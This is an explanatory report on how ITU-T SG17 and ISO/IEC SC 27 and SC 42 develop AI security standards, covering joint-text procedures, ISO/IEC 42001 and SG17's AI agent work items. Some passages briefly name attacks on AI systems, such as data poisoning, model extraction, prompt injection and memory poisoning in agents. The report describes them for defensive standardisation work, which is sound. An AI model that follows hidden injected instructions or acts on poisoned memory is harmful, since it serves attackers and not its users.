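# ITU-T Study Group 17 and ISO/IEC JTC 1 SC 27 and SC 42: who writes the security standards for AI

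## The three committees and their practice of joint standards, up to 2022

Three international committees write standards that bear on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) is the security committee of ITU-T, the standards branch of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (SC 27) works on information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) works on AI. Both are subcommittees of JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A standard here is an agreed document of requirements, guidance or definitions that companies can follow and that customers, auditors and regulators can refer to. Since the 1990s, ITU-T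 and JTC 1 have published some of their security standards jointly, each as a single text with two numbers. This practice has its own rulebook, so it is a fair basis for judging how the committees later handled AI.

### Who takes part and who votes

Governments take part in ITU-T as Member States. Companies and other organisations join as Sector Members or, with fewer rights, as Associates. A world assembly meets every four years, sets up the study groups and assigns each one its Questions, which are standing areas of work. Within a Question, a rapporteur leads the experts who draft individual documents, or work items. The finished document is called a Recommendation. According to the ITU foreword in ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2020), a joint text on the governance of information security, compliance is voluntary, even where the text uses the word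 "shall". A government or a customer can still make a Recommendation compulsory by law or contract.

JTC 1's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or ANSI in the United States. Governments and companies have no seats of their own, but company experts join the drafting groups through the national bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports 47 participating national bodies, more than 4,500 experts and over 500 standards in development.

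At the end of 2021, SC 27 had 1,905 registered experts and more than 215 publications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *SC 27 Business Plan 2022* (2022). It had 49 participating and 32 observing member countries. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, covers the systems organisations use to manage information security. SC 42 leads JTC 1's programme on AI and advises other ISO and IEC committees whose standards involve AI applications. It developed ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI. The *SC 27 Business Plan 2022* says that many AI standards have security and privacy parts and so "require close cooperation between SC 27 and SC 42".

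ITU-T lets anyone download most Recommendations for free, while ISO and IEC normally sell their standards. Neither policy fits joint texts well.

### How a text gets approved

ITU-T has two approval routes, and which one it uses depends on the subject matter. ITU-T and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2014) describe both in the guide to their cooperation.

The traditional approval process (TAP) is for Recommendations that may have regulatory or policy implications. The study group, or one of its working parties, first "determines" that a draft is mature. The draft has then passed the specialists' judgement but is not yet approved. The director of ITU-T's secretariat next consults the Member States for at least three months on whether the study group may approve the text at its next meeting, and 70% of the replies must be in favour. At the meeting, delegates work through the comments and settle the final wording.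 A single Member State's "no" suspends the process. A state with doubts can ask for four more weeks, or let the text through with its reservation noted.

The alternative approval process (AAP) covers everything else and can finish without another meeting. The study group "consents" to the draft, and the director opens a four-week Last Call in which Member States, Sector Members and Associates may comment. If nobody raises more than editorial points, the Recommendation is approved. Substantive comments, including those from companies, can delay approval. They lead either to a revised text with a three-week additional review or to the next study group meeting, where at least two Member States must oppose the text to suspend approval.

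JTC 1 develops standards through a series of ballots of national bodies. A proposal for new work goes to a three-month ballot. If it passes, experts write working drafts until the subcommittee registers the text as a committee draft (CD). The subcommittee's national bodies normally have three months to vote and comment on the CD. The editors must address every comment, and substantive changes require a second CD. The draft international standard (DIS) then goes to the wider ISO and IEC membership, with two months for translation and three for voting. Members then have two months to vote yes or no on the final draft (FDIS). Both the DIS and the FDIS need approval from 75% of the members casting a vote (ISO, 2024). A DIS that receives no negative votes can skip the FDIS ballot.

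Those fixed periods add up to 13 months, not counting the time needed to resolve comments. The fixed period under AAP is four weeks. Drafting takes years on both sides, so the real difference in speed is smaller, but the two schedules do not align without coordination.

### The rules for working together

Leaders of JTC 1 and of the CCITT, ITU-T's predecessor, met in June 1988 and produced an informal guide to cooperation. Both organisations adopted a formal version in March 1993, and by 1996 they had more than 150 joint texts. The current version dates from June 2014. ITU-T publishes it as Annex A to Recommendation A.23, and JTC 1 publishes it as Standing Document 3, which it updated in May 2022. ITU-T published an appendix of best practices, *Collaboration with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO)* (2022), in January 2022. Much of its advice is basic, such as agreeing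 meeting dates in advance and keeping one master file. The guide applies to SG17's dealings with SC 27 and SC 42, while those two subcommittees deal with each other under JTC 1's internal rules.

Under the guide, the two organisations normally work separately. Where their interests overlap, the lightest arrangement is liaison mode, in which one organisation writes and publishes the standard while the other follows the work, sends comments and refers to the result where useful. Committees usually do this through liaison statements, which are formal letters sent from one committee to another for information or for action. The organisations can also use liaison to divide the work. For the interface between a data terminal and a modem, ITU-T standardised the electrical characteristics and functions of the circuits, and JTC 1 standardised the connector and its pins.

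SG17 and SC 27 have exchanged liaison letters on security topics that only one of them was standardising. In March 2018 SG17 wrote to SC 27's working group on security management (WG 1) about guidelines for cyber insurance, which became ISO/IEC 27102. The working group replied in June, and SG17 sent comments in September. ITU-T publishes only the titles of these letters, which do not show whether the comments changed the standard.

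When both organisations plan a standard on the same subject, the guide offers two forms of collaboration. In collaborative interchange, the two working groups meet separately and pass one draft back and forth, preferably with a single editor who changes the master text only when both groups agree. This suits simple, fairly uncontroversial work and depends on some people attending both sets of meetings. For harder cases, participants from both organisations form a collaborative team, which meets as one group under an agreed convenor or two co-convenors. The team builds consensus by discussion, and the guide discourages voting while the draft is still being developed.

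The study group and the subcommittee must both agree to a mode, ideally when they first propose the work. They can move from liaison to collaboration later, but under the guide they can no longer do so once JTC 1 has submitted its project for DIS processing or ITU-T has consented to or determined its own draft. After that point the committees can still exchange letters, and JTC 1 can in some cases adopt a complete Recommendation through its fast-track procedure, but they can't write the current edition jointly. Either side may end a collaboration at any time after discussing the problem with the other, and both may keep using what they wrote together.

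Collaboration can produce common text or twin text. Common text is a single text that both sides approve. If the organisations need to differ on a technical point, the text includes both versions and marks which organisation each applies to. Twin texts are separate publications with aligned technical content but different wording. They are easier to schedule, but one can change without the other. For example, ITU-T's old security architecture for computer networks, X.800, is the twin of ISO 7498-2. ITU-T's *Listing of common and technically aligned Recommendations* (2018) shows a 1996 amendment to X.800 with no ISO counterpart.

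ITU-T and JTC 1 must coordinate their approval processes for common text. While national bodies vote on the CD, ITU-T members comment on the same draft. The text must have reached the DIS stage in JTC 1 by the time the study group determines or consents to it. The meeting that resolves the DIS comments must then produce the final text at least four months before the approving meeting under TAP, or no later than two months after consent under AAP. ITU-T approves the text first, then the editor immediately hands it over for the FDIS ballot. If a second DIS ballot is needed and runs past ITU-T's dates, ITU-T normally has to start its approval again.

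### Joint security standards in practice

The most widely used joint security standard is probably X.509, which defines the public-key certificates used for secure web connections. SG17 maintains it, and its partner in JTC 1 is SC 6, the subcommittee for telecommunications and information exchange, rather than SC 27. The 2022 business plan lists five joint projects between SC 27 and SG17, all with SG17's Question 3 and none concerning AI.

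| Subject | Recommendation | ISO/IEC standard | JTC 1 partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key and attribute certificates | X.509 (2019) | 9594-8:2020 | SC 6 |
| Security controls for telecommunications organisations | X.1051 (2023) | 27011:2024 | SC 27 |
| Governance of information security | X.1054 (2021) | 27014:2020 | SC 27 |
| Protection of personal data | X.1058 (2017) | 29151:2017 | SC 27 |
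| Biometric authentication with a hardware security module | X.1085 (2016) | 17922:2017 | SC 27 |
| Security controls for cloud services | X.1631 (2015) | 27017:2015 | SC 27 |

X.1051 shows how the routine works. It adapts SC 27's general catalogue of security controls, ISO/IEC 27002, to telecommunications companies. SG17 registered the latest revision, ITU-T's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), in March 2020 as common text under AAP. In July 2021 WG 1 sent SG17 a progress report on the fourth working draft, according to the letter's title. SG17 replied in October 2021. WG 1 sent two more letters on 8 November, and SG17's next reply is dated 20 May 2022. WG 1 answered within a month, and SG17 wrote again on 31 October 2022. ITU-T again publishes only the titles of these seven letters. The pattern looks like collaborative interchange, although a collaborative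 team would also generate letters between the parent committees. The long gaps are probably due more to meeting schedules than to disagreement.

ITU-T approved the revision on 13 June 2023. Under the guide, the FDIS ballot should have followed at once, but ISO/IEC's final draft of ISO/IEC 27011 is dated 1 November. ISO/IEC (2024) published the standard on 28 March 2024, nine and a half months after ITU-T's approval and four years after SG17 had registered the work. Joint working cannot explain all of the delay, because SC 27 issued a new edition of ISO/IEC 27002 in 2022 and had to revise a family of dependent standards to match it. ISO/IEC 27011 would have needed much of this time anyway.

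The order was reversed for X.1054. ISO/IEC published its edition in December 2020, and ITU-T approved the Recommendation on 30 April 2021, four to five months later. ITU-T had registered the revision in October 2017 and put it through TAP, although the guide describes AAP as the expected route for essentially all joint texts. Governance presumably seemed close enough to policy to call for the slower route. The text was still not settled in August 2021, when SG17's liaison officer to SC 27 submitted a paper whose title, as listed by ITU-T (2021), refers to comments "for finalizing a common text". ISO/IEC issued a corrected version in April 2022, re-edited to follow the presentation rules for common text. The listed corrections are purely editorial, so users of the earlier version probably lost little. The credit also changed. The original ISO/IEC foreword credits SC 27 with preparing the document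 in collaboration with ITU-T. The corrected foreword credits ITU-T with preparing it in collaboration with SC 27, although the introduction still credits SC 27.

X.509 had the widest gap of the three. ITU-T approved the current edition, *Information technology* (2019), on 14 October 2019, and ISO/IEC published the matching edition, *Information technology* (2020), thirteen and a half months later, on 1 December 2020. The two groups still maintain the text together. Judging by the title of a members-only report from ITU-T (2023), a working group of SC 6 and the experts of SG17's Question 11 met jointly for five days in December 2023. ITU-T lists three corrigenda and an amendment to the 2019 edition.

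### What common text costs and saves

Joint standards save work mainly for the people who use them. A telecommunications company that follows ISO/IEC 27011 also follows X.1051, so it doesn't have to reconcile two lists of controls. Each error needs only one correction, which both organisations approve. Experts also benefit, at least in principle, because they argue each point once. This matters because the same specialists face growing costs from taking part in all three organisations, as the world assembly noted in ITU-T's *Collaboration with the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission* (2024).

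However, a common text takes longer and has to pass two tests. It must satisfy 75% of the national bodies voting and also get past ITU-T's Member States. Under TAP, a single government can therefore hold up the joint version of a standard that almost every national body supports. The partners can then publish separately, but they lose the identical text. Maintenance also requires approval on both sides, so even a technical correction needs a three-month ballot in the subcommittee and approval in ITU-T.

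Readers can also lose free access to a Recommendation when it is published as common text. ISO27001security, a consultant's website, describes the 2021 edition of X.1054 as a free download. ITU-T listed the 2023 edition of X.1051 among its freely available items in March 2024, but a later ITU-T page offers it only for payment, citing the agreement with ISO and IEC. An ISO and IEC task force proposed in ISO/IEC (2024) that a JTC 1 standard should qualify for free release when an authorised identical text is free elsewhere, so a free Recommendation can undercut sales of the identical ISO/IEC standard. In October 2024 the world assembly invited the director of ITU-T's secretariat to review the agreement, at members' request, and to look for a unified approach to publishing common texts and giving access to them.

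## 2022 to 2024: three separate starts on AI security

None of SC 27 and SG17's joint projects under way in 2022 concerned AI, and the committees took up the subject separately. That year SC 27 began ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems, and SG17 published a technical report on managing the security of AI. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in general, in December 2023. These three documents had such different purposes that a joint text wasn't obviously needed, but the case for one became stronger in September 2023, when SG17 announced X.sr-AI, a draft Recommendation on security requirements for AI systems.

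### The first documents from SG17 and SC 27

SG17 published first, releasing ITU's *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* in May 2022. This technical report offers advice to organisations in the information and communication technology (ICT) industry and contains no requirements. It divides the life of an AI product into four phases, from design to destruction, and lists the threats in each. During design, an attacker can poison the training data by planting examples that teach the model the wrong behaviour. Once the product is in use, attackers can feed it inputs altered to cause errors, copy the model by querying it repeatedly, or work out whether a person's record was in the training data. An organisation that retires a system without destroying everything can leak personal data.

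The report sets six objectives. Some, such as data security and the ability to trace incidents, are about security in the usual sense, while others cover legal compliance, fair decisions and explainable behaviour. To meet them, SG17 suggests dedicated departments and specialist staff, and describes technical measures for the service, the algorithm, the data and the software platform. One is to limit how often a user can query the model, so that an attacker can't collect enough answers to reconstruct it. Most descriptions are only a few sentences long and give no test or threshold. The report lists more than 30 techniques for the design phase but only one for destruction. That technique is an evaluation of data leakage, which can detect a leak but doesn't erase anything.

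SG17 took 20 of the report's 28 defined terms from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, including "AI system", "model", "training data", "robustness" and "explainability". "Threat" comes from SC 27's ISO/IEC 27000, and "machine learning" comes from an ITU-T Recommendation on future networks. The report dates ISO/IEC 22989 to 2021, but the standard was published in 2022, so SG17 probably worked from a draft. A shared vocabulary makes the committees' documents easier to compare, but committees routinely borrow definitions, and doing so doesn't require them to cooperate on the text.

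In SC 27, Working Group 4, which deals with security controls and services, took on ISO/IEC 27090. According to its published scope, the standard will give organisations of any type or size that develop or use AI guidance on detecting and mitigating threats throughout the life cycle. It covers much the same topics as SG17's report, but for a wider audience. The comment period on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024, and the DIS ballot was still to come.

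### ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and regular checks through which an organisation controls some part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for such a system in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, and its leadership sets an AI policy and assigns roles. In a repeating cycle, staff plan and carry out the work, internal auditors check it, and management reviews the results and corrects what went wrong.

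*Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024) explains why AI needed its own management standard. Diab, who chaired SC 42, pointed out that a machine-learning system's results can vary with its training data, so choosing that data becomes another process the organisation has to control. Customers may also distrust an AI supplier and want assurance that it has considered matters such as fairness and accountability.

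The standard requires a risk assessment and an impact assessment. For example, a bank that uses a model to score loan applications must identify in the risk assessment what could prevent it from meeting its objectives for the system, such as the model approving bad loans, and estimate the likelihood and consequences. In the impact assessment, it must examine how the system could affect individuals, groups and society, including under foreseeable misuse. This covers harm to a wrongly refused applicant, even if the refusal costs the bank nothing. The bank must then take the impact assessment's findings into account in its risk assessment.

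To treat the risks, the organisation selects controls and compares them with a list in Annex A of the standard. The annex has 38 controls in nine groups:

- AI policies
- internal organisation
- resources
- impact assessment
- the system life cycle
- data
- information for users and other affected parties
- use of AI systems
- relations with suppliers and customers

The organisation can leave out controls it doesn't need and add others, but it must justify its choices in a document called a statement of applicability. Annex B gives guidance on putting each control into practice.

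An outside body can audit the management system and issue a certificate, but the certificate covers the organisation's processes and isn't evidence that a particular model is secure or accurate. Certification also began before all the supporting standards were ready. In February 2024 SC 42 was still writing ISO/IEC 42006, on the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment. In April it registered a preliminary project on how to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 and approved a proposal for a handbook for small companies, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

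ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 27001, SC 27's standard for managing information security, so an organisation can run both as one system with shared internal audits and management reviews. Neither standard requires the other. The controls in ISO/IEC 42001 complement those in ISO/IEC 27001, which cover areas such as access rights, backups and suppliers, and protect training data and model files as they would any other information.

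Even together, the two standards contain little technical guidance on AI security. None of the nine groups in Annex A is about security. The guidance in Annex B names data poisoning and model theft as threats to consider, and controls on testing, monitoring and event logs can help against them. But the bank in the example would find no method for detecting poisoned records and no measure of how well its model should resist altered inputs. It would have to record where its data came from and set its own quality requirements. This limit is sensible for a management standard because attack techniques change faster than ISO can revise a text, but it left the technical guidance to other documents, including ISO/IEC 27090.

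### How SC 42 and SC 27 divide the subject

SC 42 covers the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy, such as robustness, freedom from unwanted bias, and explainability. SC 27 covers attacks, defences and privacy. According to Diab, SC 42 works with other JTC 1 committees on general subjects such as security, and in early 2024 its structure included an ad hoc group called "Enhanced liaison with SC 27". This was a lighter arrangement than the joint working groups SC 42 had for software testing, health informatics, functional safety and natural language processing, in which two committees develop standards together. On security, SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27090 itself.

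Some of SC 42's work overlaps with security and privacy. It has published work on the robustness of neural networks, and robustness against deliberately altered inputs is also a security problem. Its functional safety project covers how security threats can make an AI system unsafe. In April 2024 SC 42 registered a preliminary project on removing identifying details from training data and assigned it to its own data working group. In October it sent a full proposal to ballot over an objection from the United States, as recorded in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Neither the April nor the October resolution gives SC 27 a role.

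SC 42 objected when SC 7, the JTC 1 subcommittee for software engineering, proposed a standard on testing machine-learning systems in 2024. It cited "significant overlap" with an existing project and preferred that the new one not go ahead. If it did, SC 42 wanted the two committees' joint group to develop it. JTC 1 could settle the matter because it is the parent of both committees. SG17 and SC 42 have no common parent, so they would have to resolve a similar overlap by agreement, through letters or meetings.

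### What SG17 told the other committees

SG17 approved its letter about X.sr-AI on 8 September 2023. The listing from ITU (2023) shows that the letter went to SC 27's Working Group 4, which was drafting ISO/IEC 27090, and to Working Group 5, which handles privacy and identity management. In SC 42, it went to the groups on trustworthiness and on use cases. SG17 also wrote to an AI security group at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and to ITU-T's Study Group 13 (SG13), which works on future networks.

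SC 42 replied on 15 November, just under ten weeks later. ITU restricts the letters to members, and the public titles don't show whether SC 42 welcomed the project, suggested changes or objected to it. ITU's liaison record lists no reply from SC 27, though SC 27 may have responded informally, since some experts attend both committees' meetings.

The committees could still have written a joint text. X.sr-AI had only just begun, and ISO/IEC 27090 had not reached the DIS stage, after which the cooperation guide no longer allows a move from liaison to collaboration. The committees kept their documents separate. This may have been sensible, because guidance and requirements are different kinds of text and a joint project would have tied SC 27 to ITU-T's approval schedule. The public record contains no explanation from either committee.

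SG17's next meeting, in February and March 2024, brought a burst of new work. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists 54 new work items, five of them with AI or machine learning as their evident subject:

| Work item | Subject | Planned route |
|---|---|---|
| X.sr-da-gai | Data annotation services for generative AI | TAP |
| X.sgGenAI | Generative AI application services | TAP |
| X.srm-fml | Federated machine learning, which trains a shared model without pooling the data | TAP |
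| X.pg-cla | Continual learning to respond to network attacks | AAP |
| TR.se-ai | Security evaluation of AI technology in ICT | Agreement, as a technical report |

Members submitted a record 187 written contributions to the meeting, 77 of them from China and 54 from South Korea. ITU-T's programme depends on what members propose, so these two countries did much to set the agenda, although the number of contributions doesn't measure their influence on the final texts.

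SG17 wrote to both JTC 1 subcommittees about TR.se-ai. ITU's *LS/o on the proposal for a new work item* (2024) dates the first version of the letter to 29 February and a revision to 1 March. SG17 added the project to its programme at the plenary that closed on 1 March, so SC 27 and SC 42 had no realistic chance to comment before SG17 adopted it, even though the letter's title calls it a proposal. They could still influence the content, since SG17 didn't plan to finish the report until August 2025.

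The same meeting set up SG17's first correspondence group on AI security, CG-AIsec. Such groups continue discussions between meetings, mainly online. SG17 announced the group in a letter to 17 recipients, including SC 42 and the same two SC 27 working groups. The letter also reported on SG17's workshop of 19 February on generative AI, security and privacy, which drew more than 270 participants. ITU lists one reply, from ITU-T's own Study Group 2, in June. The lack of other replies is weak evidence of indifference, because the letter was sent so widely.

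At its April plenary, SC 42 also approved a liaison statement to ITU-T as a whole, titled "Guidance for generative AI applications". SC 42 already had a study item with that name, so the statement was probably about its own plans rather than a reply to SG17's workshop letter.

### What the ITU assembly decided in October 2024

ITU-T's governing assembly, WTSA-24, met in New Delhi from 15 to 24 October 2024. Its members disagreed about how far ITU-T should go in writing AI standards. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT) proposed a resolution on AI safety and trustworthiness. China led the drafting, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran, according to APT's *New Res (AI)*. APT (2024) argued that ITU-T had a role in developing standards for both within telecommunications and ICT.

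Australia, Canada and the United States (2024) offered a narrower text that focused on applying AI to telecommunications. It noted that many other organisations were already writing AI standards, with JTC 1 as the example, and limited ITU-T's study groups to work "within their mandates and core competencies".

The assembly adopted a compromise closer to the narrower text. ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) instructs study groups to continue applying AI to telecommunications and ICT, including for security and reliability. Trustworthiness appears only in the preamble. The resolution acknowledges the AI work of other standards bodies without naming JTC 1 at that point, though it recalls ITU-T's experience of working with ISO and IEC. It omits the phrase "core competencies". The Internet Society likewise concluded, in the outcomes matrix of its *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly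 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024), that the assembly had limited the broader proposals to AI in support of telecommunications and ICT.

ITU's *Resolution 2* (2024) nevertheless gives SG17 a clear mandate. It confirms SG17 as ITU-T's lead group on security and assigns it three AI topics: using AI to improve security, securing AI systems, and countering threats that AI makes worse. SG13 leads on AI for future networks. SG17's work on securing AI systems must be "in support of telecommunications/ICTs", but this is a loose limit because almost every AI system runs on ICT and many provide ICT services. A general set of security requirements such as X.sr-AI could probably meet it.

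The three-country draft comes closest to an official objection to ITU-T repeating ISO/IEC work, but it is mild. It refers to JTC 1's standards but contains no request for ITU-T to stop or avoid any project. The DNS Research Federation, a non-profit that favours keeping internet standards outside ITU, was more direct. In *WTSA-24*, it welcomed the removal of the instruction on AI safety and trustworthiness, but warned that ITU's role in emerging technologies risked duplicating work in other venues. It didn't tie the warning to any particular committee.

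The assembly's rules on overlap are stronger inside ITU-T than outside it. It told SG13, SG17 and Study Group 20, which covers the internet of things, to coordinate their work on "trust" and "trustworthiness". In Resolution 2, it also told Study Group 15, which covers optical and access networks, to collaborate with outside bodies to avoid duplication, but the resolution's guidance for SG17 has no equivalent instruction. For relations with ISO and IEC, the assembly relied on a general resolution, in which ITU (2024) asked the director of ITU-T's secretariat to update the programme of cooperation among the three organisations, including the priority of their study items, and to publish it regularly.

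## 2025 and 2026: SG17 enlarges its AI security programme

In October 2024 the assembly gave SG17 a mandate to work on securing AI systems. Between April 2025 and June 2026 SG17 wrote a strategy for this work, gained a standing Question on AI security and started about 60 work items on AI. In the same period it approved three joint texts with SC 27, on cloud services, personal data and age checks. None of the AI items carries an ISO/IEC number in SG17's published lists.

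### The strategy group and its report

In April 2025 SG17 re-established its correspondence group on AI security as CG-AISEC-STRAT and gave it the new job of writing a strategy. Under the terms SG17 set out in ITU's *LS/i on the establishment of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2025), the strategy was to make SG17 "a central contributor to AI security standardization efforts within ITU-T" and help it coordinate with other organisations. The group's convenors came from China Unicom, the French company Thales, the Chinese research institute CAICT and South Africa's research council, CSIR.

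The group's tasks included mapping current and planned AI security work in ITU and other standards bodies, which could reveal duplication, and looking for chances to collaborate. SG17 wrote to invite SC 27's Working Groups 4 and 5 and SC 42's working group on trustworthiness to take part. The letter was for information only, with no question to answer and no deadline, so JTC 1's input depended on whether individual experts chose to join.

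SG17 also held a workshop in Geneva on 11 July 2025 on the security and digital identity of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The results fed into the strategy, according to ITU's *LS on SG17 AI For Good AI Security Workshop Report and Presentations* (2025). Agents had been a topic in SG17 only since December 2024.

In December 2025 SG17 agreed the resulting technical report, XSTR.AIsec, and closed the group, whose terms allowed it to run through 2026. According to the outline in ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, the report contains objectives, an analysis of SG17's strengths and weaknesses, and recommendations. The outline does not mention the map of outside work, and ITU restricts the final text to members.

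SG17's stated ambition also varies. The outline's purpose is to make SG17 "a leading actor in AI security standardization", with no limit to ITU-T. A month after agreeing the report, SG17 said more modestly in ITU's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026) that it aimed to become the lead study group for AI security within ITU-T. The broader aim makes SG17 a rival to SC 27, whereas the narrower one leaves room for SC 27 to lead in JTC 1. The difference may just be loose drafting. The work item's title also softened, from "standardization strategies" to "standardization overview" in the final text in ITU's *Agreement* (2025).

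SG17 sent the January letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols. It attached a draft of the strategy and asked for comments by 9 March 2026, about three months after it had agreed the report. SG17 promised to review the strategy regularly, so comments could still affect a later version.

### Question 16/17

Until 2026 SG17 did most of its AI security work under Question 7, on secure application services. In December 2025 it drafted a separate Question 16/17 on AI security. ITU-T's advisory group adopted the text in January 2026, and every Member State that replied to the consultation approved it. ITU announced the approval on 27 April in *TSB Circular 133* (2026). Unlike the correspondence group, Question 16/17 can develop Recommendations.

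The new Question covers four dimensions of AI security:

- security of AI, which means protecting AI systems from attacks such as model poisoning
- security through AI, such as using AI to detect and respond to threats
- security against the misuse of AI by criminals and other attackers
- security in AI-enabled applications, for example in healthcare, finance or transport

The first three match the topics the assembly assigned to SG17 in 2024. The fourth extends the programme to almost any industry that adopts AI. ISO/IEC 27090 falls under the first.

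SG17 kept some of its AI work outside the new Question, Question 16. Question 16 excludes risks specific to cloud services, big data, identity management, communication networks and distributed ledgers, which other Questions handle. Question 10 covers the identity of AI agents and the management of AI security, and Question 7 still covers agents in applications such as online shopping and digital finance. An outside committee therefore has to follow several Questions to track SG17's AI security work.

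Two of Question 16's 13 tasks concern coordination. The first is to harmonise terms, concepts and reference architectures within SG17 and with outside bodies, including a common taxonomy for the security of AI agents. SG17 already shares some terms with SC 42, because it took most of the definitions in its 2022 report from SC 42's vocabulary. The second is to keep a roadmap of AI security standards that coordinates documents across SG17 and the other ITU-T study groups. For outside bodies, it has only the general goals of interoperability and alignment.

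SG17 also plans toolkits and indicators to "assess and certify" the security of AI systems, which could be a new kind of work for the group. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes, so a certificate for the system itself would fill a gap. It could also confuse customers if SC 27 or a European committee produced different criteria.

Question 16 lists SC 27 and SC 42 among the bodies it deals with, along with two other JTC 1 subcommittees, ETSI, the European committee CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the IETF and about ten more. Inside ITU, it lists the other study groups and JCA-AI/ML, ITU-T's joint coordination activity on AI and machine learning. The list does not assign any work to these bodies, and none of Question 16's tasks mentions SC 27 or SC 42. Question 7 has a firmer commitment to SC 27, because its tasks are to develop Recommendations on application security with other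 organisations, "especially with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27".

### The growth in numbers

In March 2024 SG17 had started 54 work items, five of them evidently about AI. The AI share has since risen at each of the three main meetings with figures in the table. The AI column includes items identified as AI-related by their titles and those under Question 16.

| Meeting | New work items | On AI | Contributions | From China | From South Korea | Asia-Pacific share |
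|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 40 | 11 | 189 | 83 | 67 | 90% |
| December 2025 | 55 | 17 | 221 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 83% |
| June 2026 | 71 | 32 | 221 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 78% |

Question 16 received 18 of the 71 new items in June 2026, more than any other Question. SG17's working parties had provisionally accepted 20 of the 71 in April, at a new kind of interim meeting called a content week. Nine of those 20 moved from Question 7 to Question 16.

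SG17 turns down few proposals. It accepted 55 of 65 in December and 71 of 78 in June, according to ITU's summaries of the two meetings. It also drops few items once they have started. It dropped one in December and two in June, none of them about AI. The number of new items is therefore a better measure of members' ambitions than of SG17's output.

The output is much smaller. By the end of the June meeting, four Recommendations with AI as their main subject had reached the determined stage. They are X.2211 on security requirements for AI systems, X.2212 on federated machine learning, X.2213 on generative AI services and X.2214 on using AI to check whether an app follows its privacy policy. Determination does not guarantee approval. SG17 determined X.2210, on digital watermarking, in December but did not approve it in June.

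The contribution counts cover all of SG17's subjects, not only AI. They include fractions, presumably because SG17 divides a joint contribution among the countries behind it. ITU gives the Asia-Pacific share for June 2026 as 83%, the same as for December, but the raw count is 172.9 out of 221, or 78%. Europe sent 28.5 contributions (13%), the Americas 9 (4%), Africa 8.3 (4%) and the Arab states 2.3 (1%).

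China and South Korea still submit most of the contributions, but their combined share fell from 79% in April 2025 to 68% in June 2026. The United Kingdom accounts for much of the change, as its contributions rose from 5.5 to 18.5 over the same period. The United States and Canada, two of the three countries that tried to narrow ITU-T's AI work in 2024, together submitted seven contributions in June 2026.

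Governments also have prestige to gain from proposing new standards. Two days after the June meeting, the South Korean science ministry announced that SG17 had approved 14 new items South Korea had proposed, according to Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Secures Leadership in International Standards for AI and 6G Security*. Those items made up a fifth of the total. A ministry that counts approved items as a national success has little reason to ask whether SC 27 already has a similar project.

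### Standards for AI agents

By June 2026 SG17 had 25 work items on AI agents, 17 of them started at that month's meeting. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026) lists them for the IETF and defines an agent as autonomous software that reasons with a large language model or similar model, interprets goals and acts on a user's behalf, often by calling on tools or other agents. Not all 25 items are specific to agents. X.2211 covers AI systems in general, and X.dmst is a design method for secure systems of many kinds.

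Most of the items address problems that arise because an agent can act. X.S-AIAI covers the threats when one agent calls another agent or an outside tool. XSTR.stv-OC is a technical report on weaknesses in OpenClaw, a framework for running agents. The weaknesses include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and memory poisoning, in which false information stays in the agent's memory and affects later tasks.

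Several other items deal with identity and accountability. A company that receives an order from an agent needs to know whom the agent represents and what it is allowed to do. X.aiidm will define a common set of data for this, including the link between an agent and the person or organisation that controls it. Under XSTR.aam, an operator would attach to an agent a cryptographically protected declaration of its purpose and limits, so that others could check the agent's actions against it.

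Overlap is also a problem within SG17, as some of these items look similar. SG17 began X.S-AIA, on security requirements and guidelines for AI agents, in April 2025, and added X.aaia-sec, a security framework and requirements for autonomous agents, 14 months later. Their scopes differ in detail, as X.aaia-sec concentrates on agents that plan over long periods and acquire new skills, but the editors will need to keep the two consistent.

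SG17 asked the IETF's steering group to identify overlaps with these items and to consider making its own table of matching work by 31 August 2026, to "bring clarity and avoid duplication". SG17 reasoned that the IETF knows its own projects best. The request is sensible, although it came after SG17 had started the 17 new items. SG17 addressed the letter only to the IETF and its sister research organisation, the IRTF, not to SC 27 or SC 42.

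In June SG17 also approved a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents, FG-TIDA. ITU launched it in July at the AI for Good summit in Geneva (Davison, 2026, *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*). The group will work on terminology, trust models and the identity of agents. Anyone can attend its meetings for free, so experts from SC 27 and SC 42 can contribute ideas before SG17 turns the work into Recommendations. SG17 planned the first meeting for November in Paris, subject to confirmation.

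SG17 continued this work at its second content week, in Chongqing from 7 to 11 September 2026. ITU (2026) lists the meeting's documents, including a presentation on the focus group and a paper from the Question's co-rapporteurs titled "Question 16/17's Vision for 2028 and Beyond". SG17 also wrote to two SC 27 working groups from Chongqing, but about quantum-based security. An online plenary followed on 8 October, as shown in ITU's *Reports*. The next full meeting begins in Geneva on 20 January 2027.

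### What a listed liaison means

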